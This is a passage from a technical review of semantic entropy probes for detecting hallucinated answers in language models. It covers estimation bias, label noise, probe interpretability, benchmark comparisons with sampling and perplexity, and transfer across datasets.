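The average of these estimates is 0.27, so the method is biased downwards as well as noisy. The 0.9 in this example is the probability after any filtering of unlikely tokens. If a first token holds 90% of the probability before filtering, the filter that Kossen and colleagues used removes all the alternatives, so they never appear in the samples.

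The bias gets worse when there are many possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues give an example using Zipf's law, in which the second and third most common meanings are half and a third as likely as the first, and so on. With just five meanings, ten samples miss one on average. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few sightings.

To measure the error, McCabe and colleagues compared ten-sample estimates with a reference value from 100 samples, for five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They also tested a correction. The table gives the mean squared error, with the range across the five models:

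| Questions | Standard estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO (questions with many correct answers) | 0.35–1.91 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.69–0.83 |

On BioASQ, the standard estimate is typically off by about 1.3 or 1.4 nats, and ten samples can produce a value of at most 2.30. The probe study also used BioASQ, but its labels probably contain less of this error. McCabe and colleagues did not filter out unlikely tokens, so their models could produce more rare meanings that were missing from the samples.

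The correction starts from the number of meanings that appear exactly once. If many do, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. With n samples, k observed meanings and f₁ meanings seen once, a classic estimate of the total number of meanings, due to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f₁)

For a 6/3/1 split, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.3. A related formula shrinks the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings and gives rare meanings extra weight. It raises the entropy of the 6/3/1 split from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. When all ten answers agree, no meaning appears exactly once, so the estimate stays at 0. The version that McCabe and colleagues recommend also uses the entailment model's probabilities, which can show some variation in meaning even when every answer falls into one cluster.

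Ciosek and colleagues deal with unanimous samples more directly. Their Bayesian estimator starts with a prior distribution over the probabilities of the different meanings, updates it with the samples, and averages the entropy over the updated distribution. Suppose there are two possible meanings and every split of probability between them is equally plausible beforehand. After ten matching answers, the estimate is 0.25 nats instead of 0, because a 0.9/0.1 split could easily have produced the same samples.

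The estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled strings. If the distinct strings sampled so far account for 98% of the total probability and all have the same meaning, other meanings can share at most 2%. With one alternative meaning, the entropy is then at most 0.10 nats. These probabilities distinguish a model that is nearly certain from one that happened to give the same answer ten times.

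Ciosek and colleagues report that their estimator needs fewer samples than the standard count to detect wrong answers. With two samples per question, it had an AUROC of 0.737 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.670 for the standard count. With five samples, the figures were 0.763 and 0.734. Better detection suggests better entropy estimates, but unlike McCabe and colleagues, they didn't measure the error in the entropy itself.

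Clustering mistakes add another kind of noise. McCabe and colleagues compared an entailment model's clusters with a human annotator's on the POTATO questions. The clusterings agreed on 85% of answer pairs when the answers had several meanings and on 89% when the annotator found only one meaning. In the single-meaning cases, every disagreement splits answers that belong together and makes the entropy too high. Clustering errors can therefore offset or even outweigh the downward bias from having few samples.

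Program code allows a stricter test of whether two samples are equivalent. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains semantic entropy probes for code generation and groups the sampled programs by behaviour, using symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of specific inputs. This removes the need for an entailment model to judge wording, but the samples can still miss rare behaviours.

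### How noise limits measured fidelity

Splitting the scores into high and low removes much of this noise. If the threshold is 1 nat, the 0.9/0.1 question gets the right label in every row of the table of outcomes above. Underestimating a very high entropy doesn't change the label either, as long as the estimate stays above the threshold. The wrong labels come from questions whose entropy is near the threshold.

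Suppose the threshold is 0.45 nats, so that a 9/1 split counts as low and an 8/2 split as high. A question with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 belongs in the low class, but 26% of the time at least two of its ten samples will have the rarer meaning, and it will be labeled high. A question with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a true entropy of 0.61 nats and belongs in the high class, but it will be labeled low 15% of the time. If a test set contained equal numbers of these two kinds of question, even a probe that always output the true entropy would have a measured AUROC of only 0.80.

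Real test sets also contain many questions far from the threshold, so the limit is usually higher than that. There is a simple formula for the case in which the two classes are the same size and a random fraction e of the labels in each is wrong:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.90, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.94 would have a measured AUROC of 0.85. A measured AUROC of 0.95 is possible only if at most 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The labels behind Kossen and colleagues' best results can therefore contain little random noise, while the results near 0.7 could come from noisy labels, a poor probe or both.

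Random noise in the training labels is less of a problem, because the probe fits thousands of questions at once and the errors partly cancel. A probe can even be closer to the true entropy than the individual labels it was trained on. Suppose the hidden states of many questions resemble those of the 0.9/0.1 question. Some have estimates of 0 and others 0.50, but a probe that can't separate the questions gives them all similar scores.

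Systematic errors in the labels don't cancel, and they can make fidelity look better than it is. If the clustering algorithm often puts answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters, questions about dates will tend to have labels that are too high in both the training set and the test set. A probe that learns to give date questions a high score will then match the labels better while moving further from the true semantic entropy.

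A second batch of ten samples for each test question would show how much of the shortfall is due to sampling noise. The entropy from one batch could be used to predict the high or low labels from the other. If those predictions had an AUROC of 0.90 and the probe had 0.88, the probe would be almost as good as another ten samples. If they had an AUROC of 0.99, most of the shortfall would be due to the probe. This test doesn't require reference answers, and for 500 questions it would take only 5,000 extra generations. It wouldn't detect systematic clustering errors, since both batches would share them, so someone would have to check a sample of the clusters by hand.

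### What a linear readout shows about the model

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of hidden-state values can predict semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues go further and conclude that hidden states "implicitly capture" semantic entropy, which could mean several things. The model might represent its own uncertainty and use it when generating an answer. The uncertainty might be a by-product of competing answers that the model has already begun to compute. Or the hidden states might only contain features of the question, such as its topic and format, that tend to go with high or low entropy.

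The probe's score fell along with semantic entropy when the researchers added a passage containing the answer, so question features can't be the whole explanation. Dong and colleagues offer weaker evidence for the same view. They used UMAP to plot hidden states in two dimensions and found that states with similar probabilities for a given meaning formed distinct regions. UMAP distorts the original space to bring out clusters, so the plot can't show how well a linear boundary would separate the states.

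Linear readability may also be a general consequence of how language models are built. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces it to architectural constraints. It cites earlier work in which researchers applied a model's output layer to hidden states from the middle of the network and found that the results already resembled next-token predictions. If the architecture makes many kinds of information linearly readable, finding one more such quantity is weak evidence that it has a special role in the model.

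#### Evidence from interventions

Changing the model's internal state and observing the effect is a stronger test than only reading it. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues trained probes with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights pick out a very small set of neurons (individual numbers in the hidden state). Probes on these neurons alone predicted semantic entropy as well as probes on all of them. Intervening on the selected neurons also changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers.

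The intervention shows that these neurons can affect semantic entropy, which a probe alone cannot show. It is less clear whether the model normally uses them to represent uncertainty. Disturbing almost any part of a network can make its answers more varied, so the important comparison is with changes of the same size to randomly chosen neurons.

The fact that a few neurons are enough is weaker evidence still, because hidden states contain a lot of duplicate information. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also found that 200 neurons, about 5% of the total, recovered 98.3% of the AUROC of a full probe that separates factual from hallucinated text. But when they repeated the selection on different parts of the data, only four of the top 20 neurons were the same each time, and 100 neurons picked at random reached an AUROC of 0.840. A small set of neurons can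 therefore be enough without being the only place where the model stores the information.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked in *SCIURus* whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the signal a probe reads. Like P(IK), their probes predicted the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct, not semantic entropy. The probes used the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. The study covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

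Their main method is called causal tracing. For the question "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, and record the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output.
2. Replace the input vectors for the person's name with zeros and run the model again. Both numbers normally fall.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but restore the original hidden state at one token and one layer. Record how far each number recovers.
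4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

If the answer and the probe's signal depend on the same parts of the network, restoring a state should recover the answer and the probe's output by the same proportion. Teplica and colleagues tested this on 100 questions. In most cases, the recovery of the probe's output predicted the recovery of the answer with an R² above 0.6.

The researchers also removed components by setting the output of an attention or MLP block to zero. The probe's score followed semantic entropy less closely here, with a median R² of 0.33, but the relationship was significantly better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the probe reads a signal from the question-answering process itself, and that the model has no separate mechanism for computing its uncertainty.

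The experiments support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The probe reads the last layer, so almost any damage that changes the answer will also reach the probe. Even a separate uncertainty mechanism would be damaged if it took its input from the answering process. The causal tracing also left out questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, so it provides little evidence about cases in which the model is confidently wrong.

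The results probably apply to semantic entropy to some extent, since a model that can't recall a fact tends to give varied answers as well as wrong ones. They don't apply where variety and error don't occur together, such as when a question has many correct answers.

#### Why a simple probe is enough

Lee and colleagues also examined why such simple classifiers work. They ran pairs of factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets through three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared the average hidden state of each class. They call the direction from one average to the other the mean shift. Scoring each hidden state by its position along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.952, and replacing it with a small neural network changed the result by at most 0.002, so allowing a curved boundary made almost no difference in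 this setting.

They removed the mean-shift direction from the hidden states and took the resulting fall in AUROC to 0.499 as proof that the mean shift is essential. This would happen with any data, because removing that direction gives the two classes the same average, and a logistic regression then fits best by giving every feature a weight of zero. The comparison with the neural network is better evidence that the signal is simple.

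Regularisation mattered more than the shape of the decision boundary. For probes on the last layer of instruction-tuned models, strengthening the L2 penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 raised the average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921. Lee and colleagues call this probe "SEP", but here it separates factual from hallucinated texts, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe's score follows semantic entropy more closely. It does suggest a simple experiment, which is to retrain Kossen and colleagues' probes with a stronger penalty than the C = 1 they used.

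In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from prepared pairs of texts did not carry over to the model's own answers, where its AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The mean-shift finding is therefore a reason to try a simple probe first on entropy labels, but it isn't evidence about the direction that probe would find.

#### Whether a random network would pass the same test

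Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe can succeed on an untrained network. If a network turns its input into enough varied features, some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target. In their simulation, a network with random weights received a scrambled version of two numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

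They propose measuring how much of the hidden state the target explains, as well as how well the hidden state predicts the target. In the simulation, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's features and 99% in those of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, although a probe worked equally well on both networks. They also recommend testing whether a probe trained under one condition works under another, such as a different visual style.

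Their real-world tests used vision models, and the results fell between the two extremes. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, a probe recovered the positions of objects in an image with an R² of 0.88. A probe on an untrained copy reached between 0.33 and 0.66, depending on the probe's penalty. The positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's features and 2% in the untrained copy's.

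Semantic entropy would probably explain only a small part of the variation in a language model's hidden state, which also has to represent the topic, the grammar and the next word. The mean shift that Lee and colleagues studied accounts for less than 3% of the variation. A low figure wouldn't make the signal spurious. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their measure gives little weight to information in low-variance directions. A low figure would mean that semantic entropy is one of many features a probe can read from the hidden state, rather than one of the main ways hidden states differ between questions.

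An untrained copy of the language model would be a useful control for semantic entropy probes. The labels would still come from the trained model's answers, but the probe would read the copy's hidden states, which contain the wording of the question and no learned facts. If the copy's probe scored 0.75 and the normal one 0.90, then 0.75 would be the score achievable from wording alone, and the difference would come from what the model learned in training.

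## How much hallucination detection is lost when a probe replaces sampling?

A semantic entropy probe detects wrong answers somewhat less well than the sampling it replaces, even on questions like those in its training set. In their self-distillation study, Phillips and colleagues found that the probe's AUROC, averaged across seven recent models, was 0.045 lower on trivia and 0.035 lower on exam questions. These scores depend on how well semantic entropy indicates wrong answers as well as on how closely the probe approximates it.

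### The original comparison

Kossen and colleagues trained semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes on the same datasets and tested both on new questions from those datasets. For each combination of model and answer length, they subtracted the accuracy probe's AUROC from the semantic entropy probe's and averaged the differences over the datasets. The six averages were +2.8, +2.1, +1.3, −0.5, −1.9 and −2.0 points.

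The two kinds of probe performed about equally well. Each average covers only four datasets, so a difference has to be about 3.2 times its standard error to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest difference relative to its standard error is 2.6 times. The average of −1.9 has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the results it averages must have varied widely between datasets.

Tying with a probe trained on correctness labels is a good result for the semantic entropy probe, which was trained without them. Kossen and colleagues suggest that it may be the best unsupervised method for detecting hallucinations. This can only be true among methods that don't sample, because sampled semantic entropy is also unsupervised and outperformed both kinds of probe. Kossen and colleagues show this gap in bar charts, so the 2026 study is a better source for its size.

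### Seven newer models

Phillips and colleagues tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, SmolLM and Gemma families. They used 4,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and a subset of MMLU questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options. Each model generated 32 answers per question at temperature 1 to estimate semantic entropy. It also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which Qwen3-8B graded as right or wrong. Both probes were logistic regressions on a single hidden state at the last prompt token.

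| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Above-chance AUROC relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 100% / 100% |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | 85% / 79% |
| Accuracy probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | 89% / 110% |

The last column subtracts 0.5 from each score because guessing scores 0.5. This leaves the semantic entropy probe with 0.259 on TriviaQA, 85% of sampling's 0.304, and 0.128 on MMLU, 79% of sampling's 0.163.

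Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the threshold so that 10% of right answers trigger a false alarm. Sampling would then catch about 47% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA, and the probe about 39%. On MMLU, sampling would catch 25% and the probe 21%.

Replacing sampling with a probe explains only a small part of the gap between the probe and a perfect detector. On TriviaQA, the probe scores 0.241 below the perfect score of 1, and sampling would recover 0.045 of that, or 19%. On MMLU, sampling would recover 9% of the gap. The rest comes from errors that semantic entropy doesn't reveal and from grading mistakes.

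The accuracy probe even beat sampling on MMLU. A developer who has graded answers to similar exam questions would therefore do better to train a probe on those grades than on semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, training on grades helped much less, beating the semantic entropy probe by an average of 1.2 points.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | TriviaQA, sampling | TriviaQA, semantic entropy probe | MMLU, sampling | MMLU, semantic entropy probe |
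|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.744 | 0.706 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.806 | 0.757 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.831 | 0.787 | 0.688 | 0.663 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.805 | 0.771 | 0.693 | 0.628 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.731 | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.605 | 0.643 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe loses almost 11 AUROC points on TriviaQA and keeps only 70% of sampling's above-chance AUROC. For Qwen3 4B, it loses almost nothing on TriviaQA and does better than sampling on MMLU. Each score has a standard error of between one and two points, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points for a single model, but not one of 11. The average loss is therefore a poor predictor of the loss for a particular model.

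The loss also looks larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, over all possible thresholds. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of wrong answers, about 0.40 on TriviaQA. Averaging the results for the individual models gives 0.733 for sampling and 0.651 for the semantic entropy probe, so the probe keeps about 76% of the improvement over guessing, compared with 85% for AUROC. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUPRC falls from 0.734 to 0.540. AUPRC gives more weight to the answers with the highest scores, so it is more relevant if people have time to check only the most suspicious answers.

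Some features of the set-up affect the size of the gap. Thirty-two samples are more than most applications would draw, and a ten-sample score would probably be slightly less accurate, which would narrow the gap. The probe was applied before the model had written anything, whereas Kossen and colleagues applied theirs at the last answer token in their main comparisons. Qwen3-8B graded its own answers as well as those of the other six models, and a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

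### Predicting a whole distribution of answers

A semantic entropy probe reduces all the possible answers to one number. Phillips and colleagues wanted to keep more of the information, so they trained a small network, which they call the student, to predict where a model's answers will lie in a space of meanings. The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each of the 32 sampled answers into 128 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Principal component analysis then reduces these to the 16 directions in which the answers vary most.
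2. The student reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and outputs up to ten "clouds" of probability in this 16-dimensional space. Each cloud is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its own weight, centre and spread.
3. Training adjusts the student to put as much probability density as possible at the points where the sampled answers lie.

In symbols, for a hidden state h and a point z in the space of meanings:

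q(z | h) = Σ πₖ(h) × N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h)), summed over the clouds k

Here πₖ is a cloud's weight, μₖ its centre and σₖ its spread. A network with this kind of output is a mixture density network. For the question about Australia's capital, an ideal student would put clouds around "Canberra" (weight 0.6), "Sydney" (0.3) and "Melbourne" (0.1).

The uncertainty score is a variant of entropy called Rényi-2 entropy:

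H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z | h)² dz

For separate clusters, the integral becomes the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two random answers have the same meaning. A 6/3/1 split gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so H₂ is 0.78 nats, compared with 0.90 for ordinary entropy. The researchers chose H₂ because it has an exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians, whereas ordinary entropy needs sampling or an approximation.

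The student detected wrong answers less accurately than the simpler semantic entropy probe on TriviaQA, with an average AUROC of 0.708 compared with 0.759. On MMLU they were nearly level, at 0.623 and 0.628. The student's figures somewhat overstate its performance because they come from its best-scoring configuration for each model. For the three models with published averages over 16 configurations, the average on TriviaQA was 2.5 to 3.9 points lower than the best.

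Phillips and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between the student and the spread of the 32 sampled embeddings it learned from. On TriviaQA, the student scores 0.708, slightly better than the spread's 0.699. They attribute the advantage partly to smoothing. The spread is zero whenever all the samples agree, but the student can still give such questions different scores.

The advantage disappears if the embeddings keep more detail:

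| Numbers kept per answer | Spread of the 32 samples | Best student |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.699 | 0.708 |
| 32 | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| 64 | 0.747 | 0.701 |
| 128 | 0.757 | 0.703 |

The student matches its teacher only when compression has already removed much of the teacher's signal. The researchers expect a larger training set to help the student in higher dimensions. This is plausible, since 4,000 questions are few for learning a distribution over 128 numbers.

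#### What the distribution adds

The main benefit of a predicted distribution is that it can score a particular answer. The model would be unlikely to give an answer far from all the clouds, so the student is very good at recognising answers that belong to another question. Phillips and colleagues paired every test prompt once with the model's own answer and once with a random answer to a different prompt. The student told the two kinds of pair apart with an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.989. They suggest using this to catch tampered entries in a store of saved answers or to filter out irrelevant search results.

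Recognising a wrong answer to the right question is much harder, because "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible capitals of Australia. For this task, the density gave AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. It also did poorly on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers embedded the four options of each MMLU question and picked the one with the highest density, they were right 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 36% to 55% for the models' own open-ended answers.

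The centre of the distribution can also stand in for the consensus of many samples, although it is a point in the embedding space, not readable text. For Ministral 8B, it was closer to the average of the 32 sampled answers than the model's low-temperature answer was in 58% of cases, and in 77% of cases when the low-temperature answer was wrong.

More clouds don't always make the student better at detecting wrong answers. For Ministral 8B, the best configuration had just one cloud, so it couldn't represent two competing answers as separate groups. Across all models and settings, though, going from one cloud to ten raised the average AUROC from 0.648 to 0.666.

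#### Moving the student to the other dataset

Phillips and colleagues also tested students on the dataset they weren't trained on, using three of the models. The average AUROC fell by 4 points when students trained on MMLU were tested on TriviaQA, and by 5 points in the other direction. The researchers describe the drop as limited.

A 5-point drop matters more when the score is already low. On MMLU, students trained on that dataset averaged 0.641 for these three models, while students trained on TriviaQA averaged 0.588, so the TriviaQA students kept only about 63% of the above-chance AUROC. Students trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA kept 81%. Matching answers to questions also got worse, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84. The experiment did not include either kind of linear probe, so it doesn't show whether predicting a distribution makes a detector transfer better or worse between datasets.

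#### Does better fidelity mean better detection?

The student worked much better for some models than for others. Phillips and colleagues examined whether its fidelity explained the difference, measuring fidelity as the rank correlation between the student's entropy and the spread of the sampled embeddings on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Students with higher fidelity tended to be better at detecting wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between fidelity and AUROC across models and configurations.

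This result supports measuring a student's fidelity on held-out questions before relying on it. It doesn't prove that low fidelity causes poor detection, because models differ in many ways and each contributed several points to the plot. The result also concerns the student's fidelity to embedding spread, so it doesn't measure the semantic entropy probe's fidelity.

Qwen3 4B was the worst case, with an average fidelity of 0.315 over 16 configurations, compared with 0.418 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.597 for Ministral 8B. The researchers describe Qwen3 4B's fidelity as near zero, which is lower than their own average, though some individual configurations may have been close to zero. They suggest that the model's hidden state at the last prompt token doesn't make the uncertainty accessible.

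The semantic entropy probe's results also count against the suggested explanation. The researchers gave the student the layer from which linear probes best predicted semantic entropy. For Qwen3 4B, a semantic entropy probe reached 0.783 on TriviaQA, almost the same as sampling. The hidden state must therefore contain a useful signal, and the difficulty is probably in learning a full distribution from it with 4,000 examples.

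Changing the input also gave mixed results. Joining the hidden states of the last three layers raised the student's average AUROC by 1.4 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.8 for Ministral 8B, but lowered it by 3.2 for Qwen3 4B, perhaps because the longer input led to overfitting. Making the student wider or deeper barely helped.

### A benchmark with a mislabelled probe

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code, tool use and multilingual reading. For each model, all the detectors scored the same answers, and their scores were compared with the same grades from GPT-4o-mini. One detector is called "SEP", with a citation to Kossen and colleagues' paper, so this broader benchmark seems at first to offer a second test of the approximation.

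This "SEP" is an accuracy probe. The benchmark's overview table lists its training signal as semantic entropy, but the implementation notes describe a logistic regression trained to predict 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. It uses both the last prompt token and the last answer token. Since its training doesn't involve semantic entropy, its results aren't evidence for or against using a probe to approximate semantic entropy.

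The table shows the average AUROC over all 17 datasets for the first four models and over seven datasets for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity is a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. MIND is another classifier that reads hidden states, and Li and colleagues trained it on the same correctness labels.

| Model | Sampled semantic entropy | Perplexity | "SEP" (an accuracy probe) | MIND |
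|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.603 | 0.732 | 0.778 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.588 | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.620 | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.796 |

The name "semantic entropy probe" is misleading for the benchmark's probe. That probe beats semantic entropy on every model, by up to 17.5 points, but this doesn't show that semantic entropy probes beat the quantity they approximate. Nor do its results on Qwen3-8B show that semantic entropy probes fail on that model. The uneven results may have to do with the choice of layer, because the benchmark's probe uses the last available layer by default, while Kossen and colleagues' accuracy probes often worked best in the middle of the network.

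The benchmark's cost analysis also reports an AUROC of 0.734 for "SEP-SE", compared with 0.644 for sampled semantic entropy. SEP-SE seems to be a probe trained on entropy labels, judging by its name and its five extra generations per question. This result is weak evidence because Li and colleagues don't define SEP-SE, and they profiled it on one model with at most 100 examples from each of four datasets.

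The name "SEP" has caused confusion because papers use it for different probes. Lee and colleagues' SEP separates factual from hallucinated texts, whereas Phillips and colleagues trained theirs on high and low semantic entropy. Readers need to check the training labels before using a published SEP result.

#### Why sampled semantic entropy scored so low

The benchmark's scores for sampled semantic entropy are low. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Li and colleagues report 0.709, while Phillips and colleagues report 0.851. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but a difference of 14 points suggests that the way they computed the entropy also matters.

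The benchmark drew only five samples per question. If all five agree, the entropy is exactly 0. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, and a tie counts as half a success. Suppose all five samples agree for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 32% of the pairs are tied, and another 8% are in the wrong order because the wrong answer scores 0 and the right one doesn't. Even if every other pair is in the right order, the AUROC is only 0.76.

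The weighting of the samples may also have lowered the semantic entropy scores. The benchmark turns each sample's log-likelihood into a weight and describes no correction for answer length. Without one, longer answers get almost no weight. If two answers disagree and their log-likelihoods are −2 and −8, their weights are 0.998 and 0.002, and the entropy is about 0.02 nats. Counting each answer equally would give 0.69. The benchmark also used a different entailment model from Kossen and colleagues' and included long solutions to mathematics problems, which are harder to compare for meaning than names or dates. On mathematics, the semantic entropy score for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.509, close to chance.

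Results on the benchmark's small datasets deserve less weight than results on its large ones. Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether a high or a low score should indicate an error, so a reported AUROC can't fall below 0.5. This hardly matters with large test sets, but on HumanEval, which has only 33 test questions, a useless detector would average an AUROC of almost 0.6.

### Is token likelihood enough?

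Perplexity beat sampled semantic entropy on average for every model in the benchmark, and on all seven datasets for Llama-3.3-70B. It is also very easy to compute. For an answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(tᵢ)), summed over the tokens

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its perplexity is 1.67. The minimum is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1. The model computes these probabilities as it generates the answer, so perplexity needs no extra samples, no answer key and no training. A semantic entropy probe shares the first advantage over sampling and the second over accuracy probes, but it still needs a labelled training set.

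The benchmark's results show that perplexity can be a strong baseline for short answers. They don't show that it beats semantic entropy in general, because the benchmark's version of semantic entropy was weak. On TriviaQA, perplexity reached 0.910 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.831 for Llama-3.2-3B. The semantic entropy probes in Phillips and colleagues' study scored 0.744 and 0.757 for the same two models. Their study did not include perplexity, and the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts, answers and graders differed. The probes still scored far enough below perplexity to justify a direct test.

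Perplexity depends on wording as well as meaning, which is its main theoretical weakness and one it shares with entropy over strings. This matters little when the whole answer is a single word such as "Canberra" and more when it is a sentence.

Hidden states also seem to contain information about correctness that the likelihood of an answer doesn't show. In the benchmark, MIND's average AUROC was 2.5 to 9.4 points higher than perplexity's, depending on the model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using a much simpler method and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50 questions with known right and wrong answers, ran the model on each question paired with each of its answers, and subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They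 score a new answer by projecting its hidden state onto this direction, which takes one forward pass and one dot product.

This score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. It was also better at selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-2B was correct 44.4% of the time when answers were chosen by log-probability and 66.5% when they were chosen by the new score. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their outputs use.

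The comparison slightly disadvantages log-probability, which uses no labelled examples. Some of the advantage may also come from learning what right answers look like in a given benchmark. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another in two of the three models they compared, and that a direction learned from science questions didn't work on misconceptions. A direction that represented correctness in general should transfer better.

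Even if hidden states contain this extra information, a semantic entropy probe may not pick it up. Its training labels measure how much the model's outputs vary, so it learns to predict the output distribution, not to find knowledge that the outputs fail to reflect. MIND and the correctness direction were both learned from right and wrong answers, so their advantage over likelihood supports accuracy probes, and only indirectly semantic entropy probes.

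Perplexity is a direct alternative to a probe that reads the last answer token, but not to one that reads the last prompt token, because perplexity isn't available until the model has written an answer. A developer can check whether the first kind of probe improves on perplexity by fitting two logistic regressions on a few hundred graded answers, one using perplexity alone and the other using perplexity and the probe's score. If the second doesn't have a higher AUROC on a separate set of graded answers, the probe adds nothing to perplexity.

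## Do the probes carry over to new kinds of questions?

In most of the comparisons so far, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but users of a deployed model will ask about other things. Semantic entropy probes transfer better than accuracy probes, at least between datasets of short factual questions, but sampling still detects more errors. For other changes, such as a new language or a new version of the model, the recent evidence comes almost entirely from probes trained on other labels.

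### The 2024 transfer test

Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one of their four datasets and tested it on the other three. A dataset's score is the average over the three probes trained elsewhere. They did this for both kinds of probe and compared how well each detected wrong answers:

| Model | Answers | Lead of the semantic entropy probe (AUROC points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
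| Mistral-7B | short | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | short | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | long | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | long | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The six leads average 7.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The accuracy probes therefore lost about seven points more than the semantic entropy probes did on a new dataset. The leads don't show how much the semantic entropy probes lost. If both kinds of probe start at 0.80, the lead is seven points whether the semantic entropy probes fall to 0.75 and the accuracy probes to 0.68, or they fall to 0.67 and 0.60.

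Four of the six leads exceed the 3.2 standard errors needed for significance with four datasets, while those for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with short answers are slightly below that threshold. The lead varied between datasets and was particularly large on BioASQ, the biomedical dataset. For example, leads of 7, 7, 7 and 21 points would give exactly Mistral-7B's average and standard error. A developer whose questions resemble the other three datasets may see a smaller benefit than the average suggests.

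Kossen and colleagues describe the training inconsistently. Their main text and appendix say they trained each probe on a single dataset, but the captions of two layer-by-layer charts say they trained it on every dataset except the one used for testing. The appendix refers specifically to the tables and bar charts, so the leads above should come from single-dataset training. That is the harder test, because a probe trained on three datasets is less able to rely on the quirks of one.

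Semantic entropy measured by sampling, entropy over strings and P(True) all still had higher AUROCs than either probe. The two entropy measures have no training set, so a new dataset can't differ from the data they were trained on. P(True) uses a few worked examples in its prompt, but which dataset they came from usually made no difference.

### Why entropy labels might transfer better

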